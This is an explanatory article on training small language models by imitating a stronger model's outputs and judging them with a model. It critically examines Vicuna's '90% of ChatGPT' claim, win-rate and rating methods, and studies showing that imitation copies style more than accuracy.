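# Training smaller models on a stronger model's outputs and judging them with a model

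## How imitation training and model-judged comparison work

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The strongest models are expensive to build, and many of their owners sell access to them without releasing the models themselves. A developer who wants a cheaper chatbot can collect answers from such a model, called the teacher, and train a smaller model, called the student, to reproduce them. This practice is known as imitation training. Since 2023, developers have often used another model, the judge, to compare the student's answers with the teacher's, and have taken the verdicts as evidence that the student is about as good. An early example is Vicuna, a chatbot whose makers reported in March 2023 that it had reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality.

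### From base model to student

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting the same parameters (weights) as the earlier training. In imitation training, each example is a prompt paired with an answer from the stronger model, called the teacher. Developers collect these examples by querying the teacher or by gathering conversations its users have posted online.

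The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the teacher's answer, the student assigns some probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote. The training loss adds up how improbable those tokens were:

L = −Σ log p(next token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the teacher's answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which add up to a loss of 3.22. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, mainly by raising the probability of the third token. If that probability rises to 0.6 and the others stay the same, the loss drops to 1.43.

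The loss is summed over the answer only. The prompt affects the probabilities but adds nothing to the loss, since the student should learn to answer questions, not write them. The Vicuna Team (2023) computed the loss this way, as did Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a critical test of imitation training. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so if the teacher wrote a false sentence, the loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write it too.

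### What the text leaves out

Imitation training is one of a family of methods called distillation. The classical version gives the small model more information to learn from. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks to match all the probabilities that a large network assigned, including those of the wrong answers. They pointed out that a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. These relative probabilities contain information about how the large network generalises. To give the small probabilities more influence on training, they divided the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution.

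In a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the probabilities of a large network, which itself made 67. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about them only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

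An example language with three words shows what is lost when only the word the teacher chose is available. After "At dusk the sky turned", the teacher happens to write "red".

| | red | orange | square | Loss on the text | Loss on all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 2.11 |

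The text-only loss is the same for Students A and B because both give "red" the same probability, even though Student B also gives substantial probability to "square". The full loss is −Σ q(word) log p(word), where q is the teacher's probability, p is the student's and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that this loss reaches its minimum when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Student A's 0.72 is therefore the lowest possible value here. The text-only loss on this one example keeps falling until "red" has probability 1, so training on it lowers the probability of "orange" even though the teacher rated it a good alternative.

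More text would repair some of this. If the teacher completed the sentence a thousand times, it would write "orange" about 390 times, so text gives a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, noted that sampling from the teacher estimates the full loss. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, kept only a few of the teacher's probabilities at each position of ordinary web text. With the 12 most likely tokens, the student ended with a loss of 2.87, worse than the 2.81 it reached with no teacher. With about 12 tokens drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities, it reached 2.75, the same as with the full distribution. A chatbot transcript supplies only one token per position, and sampling a long answer again rarely produces another token after the same preceding text. The sample is also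 skewed if the teacher's settings favour its most likely words.

The "earlier tokens" in the formula also differ between training and use. During training they come from the teacher, but in use the student has to continue from its own. If the student makes a wrong step in a calculation, the teacher's flawless solution doesn't show how to continue from there. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result in which a small error rate ε per step can lead to a total error that grows as εT² over T steps. On-policy distillation, the subject of their survey, addresses this by having the teacher guide the student on its own partial answers.

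Developers often have to train on a teacher's text alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models*, explain that the full-probability loss needs access that the owners of models such as GPT-4 do not give. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) cites the same obstacle in training software agents that operate websites. Text carries less information than full probabilities, but in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, students trained on GPT-4's text generally beat students trained on the full probabilities of Llama-2-70B, a weaker teacher.

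### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of judging prompts and the rules for counting the results. One example is a multiple-choice question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, followed by a request for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B (Assistant A), a base model from Meta, lists "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations. Vicuna-13B (Assistant B), the same model after fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations, writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

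The judge, GPT-4, receives both conversations in a single prompt, labeled A and B. The standard prompt instructs it to act impartially, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. It must write a brief explanation and then give its verdict in a fixed format as A, B, or C for a tie. Only the verdict is included in the count. Here, GPT-4's explanation described A's answer as repetitive and B's as more helpful, relevant and detailed.

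In pairwise comparison, judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped. An answer had to win both times, and they counted a split as a tie. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) averages the results of the two orders instead. The number of ties also depends partly on the prompt's wording. Zheng and colleagues offer a tie as an ordinary option, whereas a prompt printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows one only if the responses are "truly indistinguishable".

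In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, typically from 1 to 10, and the evaluator can compare two scores to get a pairwise result. This requires less judging when there are many models, because thirty models make 435 pairs but need only thirty sets of scores. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores can fail to reflect small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

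Reference-guided judging adds a reference solution to the judge's prompt. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, GPT-4 accepted $295 as the total of a bookshop bill that came to $280, although it computed the bill correctly when asked to solve the problem separately. Over ten mathematics problems, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when it was prompted to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution it had produced separately. References also help outside mathematics. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models grading single answers matched human preferences 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% with one. Many open-ended requests have no suitable reference, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists these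 three formats as the common ones.

### From verdicts to win rates and ratings

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, and it means little unless the evaluator states how ties are counted. If a student wins 10 of 100 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 30, its win rate is 10% when ties count as losses, 25% when ties are excluded, and 40% when each tie counts as half a win.

| Rule | Student | Teacher |
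|---|---|---|
| Count wins only | 10% | 30% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 40% | 60% |
| Drop ties | 25% | 75% |
| Count wins and ties ("at least as good") | 70% | 90% |

All four rows describe the same verdicts. With more than two models, evaluators often average each model's win rate across all opponents, which can hide a difference between two of them. On the coding questions of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's average win rate was 56.3% and the older GPT-3.5's was 55.0%. The averages were close partly because both models failed some of the hard questions, but GPT-4 was clearly better in direct comparisons between the two.

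The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns verdicts into ratings on a common scale. Each model gets a number, a for model A and b for model B, and the chance of a win depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the higher-rated model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The evaluator chooses the ratings that make the observed verdicts most probable, and can then use them to predict matches that never took place. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and if B beats C two times out of three, they are 2 to 1. The odds multiply, so A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

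That prediction assumes that one number captures a model's strength. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of ratings fits the results. The basic formula also doesn't account for ties, and the evaluator's rule for handling them affects the ratings. In the example above, the student trails by 0.41 if ties count as half a win and by 1.10 if the evaluator drops them.

### What "parity" can mean

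A parity claim is a claim that a student is about as good as its teacher or another strong model. The claim may be that the student is "at least as good in 70% of cases", but the table shows that such a student can still lose three times as often as it wins. In the study by Gudibande and colleagues, for example, crowd workers rated about 70% of the student's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

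A student's score as a percentage of its teacher's is different from how often it matches or beats the teacher. If a judge gives the student 8 and the teacher 9 on every question, the student has 89% of the teacher's score but loses every comparison. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, but the judge rated it equal or better on only 45% of the same questions. The scale also makes the weaker model look better, since a worthless answer graded 1 out of 10 still gets a tenth of full marks.

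An even win rate is a stronger claim than either, but it is an average over the questions the evaluator chose. A student that wins forty writing tasks and loses forty mathematics tasks has an even win rate. Chance also affects the result with 80 questions. If there are no ties, a student with a true win rate of 50% will score between about 39% and 61% in 95% of repetitions.

Accuracy on tests with known answers is a separate measure from a judge's preference, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4 gave it 5.95 out of 10, compared with 2.61 for the base model LLaMA-13B. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the Vicuna model scored 37.3% and LLaMA-13B scored 47.0%.

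Two models with equal accuracy can still behave differently. If each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, they may have only 20 correct answers in common. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that equal scores on one measure do not imply equal abilities in other areas, such as knowing when not to answer. Wang cites work on distilled coding models in which targeted tests revealed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores.

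### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is reliable, because it gives the same number each time, but it is not a valid measure of weight. Repeated weighing cannot reveal the error, which shows up only when the owner weighs an object of known weight. The owner can still track gains and losses, because a constant error cancels out. A scale that added a kilogram for every ten centimetres of the user's height would be just as repeatable, but it could rank people of different heights in the wrong order.

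A judge that favours long answers makes a systematic error whenever one model writes at greater length than the other. Asking more questions reduces the random error in a win rate but not this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that judges can score above 0.95 out of 1 for giving the same verdict on a repeated test and still have a severe position bias, which is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The study measures agreement between raters mainly by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Zheng and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in 2023. When they added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, the share of verdicts that held after the two answers were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but GPT-4's agreement with human raters stayed about the same.

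## Spring 2023: small chatbots said to reach 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality

The Vicuna team announced its chatbot on 30 March 2023, less than five weeks after Meta launched LLaMA, Vicuna's base model. Meta had not made LLaMA's weights public, but they leaked within about a week, giving outside developers a capable base model to fine-tune. The developers still needed tens of thousands of example answers in the style of an assistant. Having people write these is slow and costs money, so developers adopted a method for generating them with a language model.

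### Self-Instruct: a model writes the tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round, their program drew eight instructions from the pool of tasks and showed them to GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, which continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an example for each new instruction. For an instruction to write an essay on a given topic, the example might have "school safety" as the input and the essay as the output.

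For classification tasks, the researchers had GPT-3 pick the label first and then write a text to match. When it wrote the sentences first for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct ones, so nearly all the examples had the same label. The program discarded instructions that were worded too similarly to existing ones or that mentioned things like images or graphs, and added the rest to the pool.

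This produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% came with an acceptable output. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own examples still raised its score for overlap with reference answers on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of a version that OpenAI had trained with human annotations. There was no stronger teacher, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have gained new knowledge from the examples. Before fine-tuning, it had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the faulty examples gave useful guidance, because most of them had the right format or were partly correct.

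### Alpaca: a stronger model writes the answers

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, kept the 175 seed tasks and simplified the procedure. Its main change was to generate the new tasks and answers with a stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which already followed instructions well. The student was LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models. Generating the 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

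Five of the student authors then did a blind comparison of answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the researchers, who acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. With only 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The test instructions also came from the *Self-Instruct* project, so they resembled the tasks in Alpaca's training data.

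Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the city lost that status in 1974. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which they attributed to its teacher's short answers.

### Vicuna: training on shared conversations

The Vicuna team collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. It filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality ones and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on the rest. The advantages over Alpaca's data were that real users had written the prompts and that many conversations ran over several turns, so the student could learn to handle follow-up questions. The team also raised the maximum length of a training example from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048.

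The examples were free, and the training cost about $300. That covers only the last step, which used eight GPUs for a day, or 192 GPU-hours. The Vicuna Team lists 135,000 GPU-hours for Meta's training of LLaMA-13B, about 700 times as much. The $300 also excludes OpenAI's spending on ChatGPT, which supplied the answers.

Other groups released similar student models within days. In *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) collected about a million answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo in one week in March. They removed refusals, malformed text and very short answers, then trained LLaMA-7B on the remaining 437,605 examples for about $100. In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley combined ShareGPT conversations with public datasets and spent less than $100 on computing.

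Geng and colleagues had about 100 crowd workers, instead of a model, compare answers, and Koala matched or beat ChatGPT in more than half of the cases. They noticed that Koala stated false things with great confidence. They suspected that small models pick up the confident style of larger ones before they become as factual, and members of the same group tested this in May.

### Eighty questions and four pairs of totals

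The Vicuna team thought the questions used for Alpaca had become too easy, because the best chatbots could all answer them well and people struggled to tell the answers apart, so it had GPT-4 write new ones. The team chose eight categories, including roleplay, coding and mathematics, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up), and selected ten questions for each. It collected answers from LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-13B, ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard.

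GPT-4 was also the judge. It received a question with Vicuna's answer and one other chatbot's answer, and scored both for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning* (2023), which also used Vicuna's questions, includes a prompt of this kind that asks for two scores from 1 to 10 on the first line and an explanation after them. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation can justify the scores but cannot influence them.

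The team added up the scores over the 80 questions, for a possible maximum of 800.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a percentage of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513.0 | 694.0 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583.0 | 704.0 | 121% |
| Bard | 664.0 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693.0 | 638.0 | 92% |

The headline figure comes from the last row. Vicuna averaged 8.0 per question and ChatGPT 8.7. GPT-4 rated Vicuna equal or better on 45% of the questions, or 36 of the 80. If Vicuna had tied those 36 and lost the other 44 by 1.25 points each, it would have finished exactly 55 points behind, with 92% of ChatGPT's total.

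The announcement also reported that GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to LLaMA and to Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions. This figure is easy to confuse with the first 90%, but it is the share of comparisons Vicuna won. Against ChatGPT, that share was at most 45%.

Vicuna's total also varies with the opponent, from 638 beside ChatGPT to 704 beside Alpaca. That 66-point spread is larger than the 55 points that separated Vicuna from ChatGPT. The team describes collecting answers once from each chatbot, so the same 80 answers presumably earned all four totals. Some of the variation may be chance, but the pattern suggests that GPT-4 gave Vicuna lower scores when the other answer in the prompt was better.

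### An untuned model with 68% of ChatGPT's quality

LLaMA-13B's row makes it possible to check what the percentages mean. LLaMA had 513/694, or 74%, of Vicuna's total, and Vicuna had 92% of ChatGPT's. Multiplying the two gives

513/694 × 638/693 = 0.68

The reasoning behind the 90 percent claim implies that LLaMA, a base model not trained to answer questions, already had 68% of ChatGPT's quality. Few people who used both would have agreed. The calculation assumes that LLaMA's ratio to Vicuna would carry over to a comparison with ChatGPT, which the team did not run. If LLaMA lost points against a stronger opponent, as Vicuna did, a direct comparison would have given a lower figure.

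A ratio such as 90% makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero. A day at 20°C isn't twice as warm as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. GPT-4's scale had no zero, and even LLaMA's answers averaged 6.4. If an answer scoring 5 is already useless to the person asking, and only the points above 5 count, Vicuna has 81% of ChatGPT's quality and LLaMA has 31%. The judge's scores and the ranking stay the same, but the headline would have been much less impressive.

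The difference between a 7 and an 8 may also be larger or smaller than the difference between a 3 and a 4, but adding up scores treats them as equal. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, point out that this distorts the results and that more data cannot fix it. They recommend a statistical model that estimates the spacing between scores and the severity of each judge. Judges also differ in how much of a scale they use. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how one judge might give all five scores on a 5-point scale while another gives only 3, 4 and 5. A percentage computed from the second judge's scores could never fall below 60.

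The Vicuna team's later results show how much the percentages depend on the test. About three months after the announcement, the team had GPT-4 grade answers one at a time on 80 harder questions, each with a follow-up. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* lists these grades alongside accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The Vicuna model listed is a newer version.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Vicuna-13B | LLaMA-13B | Vicuna as % of GPT-3.5 | LLaMA as % of GPT-3.5 |
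|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's grade out of 10 | 7.94 | 6.39 | 2.61 | 80% | 33% |
| MMLU accuracy | 70.0% | 52.1% | 47.0% | 74% | 67% |

LLaMA's score is 33% of the stronger model's by one measure and 67% by the other. A model with no knowledge would not score zero on MMLU either, since guessing among four options earns about 25%.

By then other researchers had adopted the ratio. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a cheaper way to fine-tune large models, reused Vicuna's 80 questions and reported that its chatbot Guanaco-65B reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. Vicuna scored 94.9%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. Guanaco learned from conversations written by volunteers, not from a teacher model. Because GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first, the researchers averaged the scores over both answer orders. *QLoRA* also cautioned that it was unclear what an 8 out of 10 means in different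 situations, and recommended pairwise comparisons instead. On the harder questions in the LMSYS table, Guanaco-65B scored 6.41, or 81% of GPT-3.5's score.

### How the claim lost its asterisk

The Vicuna team put an asterisk after "90%" in the title of its announcement. In the accompanying note, it called the test "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4" and said more rigorous evaluation was needed. The team also wrote that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, although the test included such questions. It listed reasoning, mathematics and factual accuracy among Vicuna's weaknesses.

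Some of the coverage repeated the warning that the method was "non-scientific". The Decoder, a technology news site, did so under the headline "GPT-4 likes this chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT", which is close to what the test measured. *Collaboration releases Vicuna* (2023), a press release from MBZUAI, one of the universities involved, omitted the warning. It credited the chatbot with "90% of the subjective quality of ChatGPT" and did not mention GPT-4's role, so a reader would naturally assume that people had done the rating. It concluded that cheaper models need not compromise on quality.

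Research papers also repeated the number. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *MiniGPT-4*, a system for describing images, on top of Vicuna, which they said was reported to achieve 90% of ChatGPT's quality. They named GPT-4 as the evaluator but left out the caveat. In August, *Text2KGBench* (2023), a benchmark for extracting structured facts from text, repeated the claim as "90% performance" and tested Vicuna on a task that had little to do with the original 80 questions.

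The most widely read version came from Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, who circulated an internal memo in early April arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over freely available models. Google staff quickly shared it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) made the memo public on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, which printed the full text in the newsletter SemiAnalysis and added that they disagreed with it.

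Sernau had noticed that the evidence was weak. In the memo's timeline, he puts Vicuna's "parity" with Bard in quotation marks and calls the evaluation method "suspect", but maintains that the model was materially better than earlier ones. He is less careful in the main argument, where he describes the best open models as "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He lists Koala's result under a heading that says real humans can't tell the difference between it and ChatGPT. But the crowd workers had been asked which answer was better, and Sernau concedes in the same entry that ChatGPT kept a slight edge.

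The press simplified the argument further. Sernau had written in the memo that people would not pay for a restricted model "when free, unrestricted alternatives are comparable in quality", but also that Google's models still held a slight edge. In *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, Daniel (2023) wrote in Fortune that, according to Sernau, the open alternatives were now "comparable in quality". Daniel mentioned neither Vicuna's evaluation nor Sernau's doubts about it.

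## May 2023: a test of whether imitation copies ability or style

Members of the Berkeley group behind Koala suspected that students pick up style before accuracy. To test this, they trained a series of students on ChatGPT's answers and compared people's ratings of them with their scores on tests that have known answers. Gudibande and colleagues posted the results in May 2023 and concluded that "model imitation is a false promise". In the conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), they added a mathematics test and a summarisation task and softened the conclusion. They wrote that imitation could teach a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but fell short in many other ways.

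### Broad and targeted imitation

The researchers trained some students to copy the teacher on everything that users ask (broad imitation), as Vicuna's makers did, and others to copy it on a single task (targeted imitation).

For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT answers that were already public: about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The requests were varied. In a sample of 50 from ShareGPT, 31% asked for a piece of writing, while general questions and coding made up 16% each.

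One set of targeted data imitated Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia. The researchers picked ten question-and-answer pairs, then repeatedly showed ChatGPT a random five and asked for similar pairs until they had 6,000. For the other set, ChatGPT summarised 200,000 passages.

The base models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of LLaMA. The researchers also varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, to compare the benefit of more data with that of a larger base model.

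About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three workers rated each pair of answers, shown in random order and without the models' names, and the majority decided. The researchers left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers. The ratings cost about $5,000, more than fifty times Koala's computing bill, which helps explain why developers were turning to model judges. GPT-4 also judged answers to the same prompts, following the Vicuna team's procedure.

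The four tests with known answers were MMLU, Natural Questions, HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words).

### High ratings without higher accuracy

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings favoured ChatGPT somewhat more but followed the same trends. On the four tests, however, broad imitation left accuracy about the same as the base model's or lowered it, and adding more conversations did not help.

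The clearest contrast is between the two kinds of training data:

| Training | Natural Questions, 7B | Natural Questions, 13B | News summaries, 7B | News summaries, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Targeted imitation | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, the 13B base model trailed ChatGPT by 11 points. Targeted imitation closed 7 of them, and broad imitation added another 5.

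The drop from 20 to 15 does not necessarily mean that the student lost knowledge. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and a student trained on conversations may put the right name in a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. Much of the gain from targeted imitation probably came from practice in giving short answers, using knowledge the base model already had. Its training answers were a few words long, as the test requires, and 6,000 pairs can cover only a small share of the questions that could be on the test.

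The summarisation results are less clear. Broad imitation raised the 7B model's score by 6.6 points, nearly as much as the 7.1 points from targeted imitation. The score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Broad imitation could plausibly help with this task because the article supplies the facts, so a student model can improve without knowing more.

A larger base model helped more consistently than more imitation data. Going from 7B to 13B parameters added 5 points on Natural Questions after either kind of imitation. Crowd workers and GPT-4 both rated larger models higher, but their ratings soon levelled off as imitation data increased. The researchers concluded that open-source developers would gain most by building better base models. They used size as a stand-in for quality, and noted that better training data or methods could also improve a base model.

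These results are about 2023 models. The largest student had 13 billion parameters, and later students gained ability by training on a teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. The finding that more imitation data does not help applies only to small, broad datasets, which the researchers estimated at roughly a thousandth of what a base model learns from. They thought that matching ChatGPT broadly might take a far larger and more varied dataset, which they did not try to build. Their targeted students show that imitation can raise accuracy on a task that the data covers well.

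The researchers listed three other factors that could change their conclusions:

- OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training data, which may have included some of the test questions. That would make the gap between student and teacher look too large.
- They trained only on the teacher's answers. A developer could also have the teacher give feedback on the student's own answers and train on that.
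- They collected data in simple ways. Choosing prompts according to what the student still gets wrong might achieve more with the same amount of data.

### What the students copied

To find out what the students had learned, the researchers compared the form of the students' answers with that of ChatGPT's. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, they also compared two ChatGPT answers with each other to show how close a perfect copy would come.

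| | LLaMA | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 150 million tokens, the student matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as often as ChatGPT matched itself. Just 20 million tokens were enough for it to sound as authoritative as ChatGPT. The students also became less toxic, like ChatGPT.

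One example shows how this could mislead a rater. The question was how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method in reinforcement learning. ChatGPT explained that these algorithms add a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is and makes learning more stable. The student's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. But it claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard method has no critic. The researchers judged this answer completely inaccurate.

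A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would have to look it up to notice the error, and otherwise can judge only the answer's fluency and structure. Gudibande and colleagues argued that this is why the ratings were so high, and recommended expert raters and harder prompts. They were surprised that GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern, and suggested that language models may share some human biases. Their explanation fits the data, but they did not test it by changing an answer's style but not its content.

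### Training on facts the student does not know

The researchers think accuracy stayed flat because a base model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its original training, and fine-tuning mainly trains it to use that knowledge. They credit this view to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. It implies that imitating a better model may do harm, because the better model's outputs draw on knowledge the student lacks.

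Suppose ChatGPT's answer names the town where a minor novelist was born. If the student model already associates the novelist with that town, training makes it more likely to use that association. If it doesn't, the loss still falls when it gives the town a higher probability. Over thousands of such examples, the student may learn to answer birthplace questions by confidently naming a place, whether or not it has learned the right one.

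Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran a controlled test of this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked the base model each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

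The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned everything.

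Because the harm comes late in training, stopping early avoids most of it. Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" also helps. A model trained this way declined to answer about 40% of the test questions and answered 61.8% of the rest correctly, compared with 43.0% for a model that answered everything.

It is uncertain how much the mechanism explains about the 2023 students, because Gudibande and colleagues went through their training data only once, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes and then fell. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings differed, but a format mismatch seems at least as likely to have caused the drop on Natural Questions.

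In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) question whether the model is learning to guess. They taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. If the model were learning to answer without knowledge, both sets should do similar damage. But after a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points from its peak. With the codes, it fell by at most 4 points. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

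They also found a similar contrast to the 2023 one in a newer model. After they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples, the rate at which a judge model preferred its answers rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, but its accuracy on facts outside the training data fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. When they updated only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, the preference rate still rose to 47.2%, and factual accuracy rose to 86.0% instead of falling.

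The evidence for the guessing account is stronger for long answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split training answers into separate claims and checked which ones the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall. They then trained versions of the model on the same prompts, varying the share of known claims in the answers, and asked each version for biographies of 500 people.

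| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, yet the model trained only on known claims refused far more often. This would be expected if unknown claims teach a model to answer even when it doesn't know. Although the added refusals were an improvement, this model also gave the fewest correct facts. The two studies are compatible because Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts the model used to know, while many of the biographies required facts it had probably never learned well.

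### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

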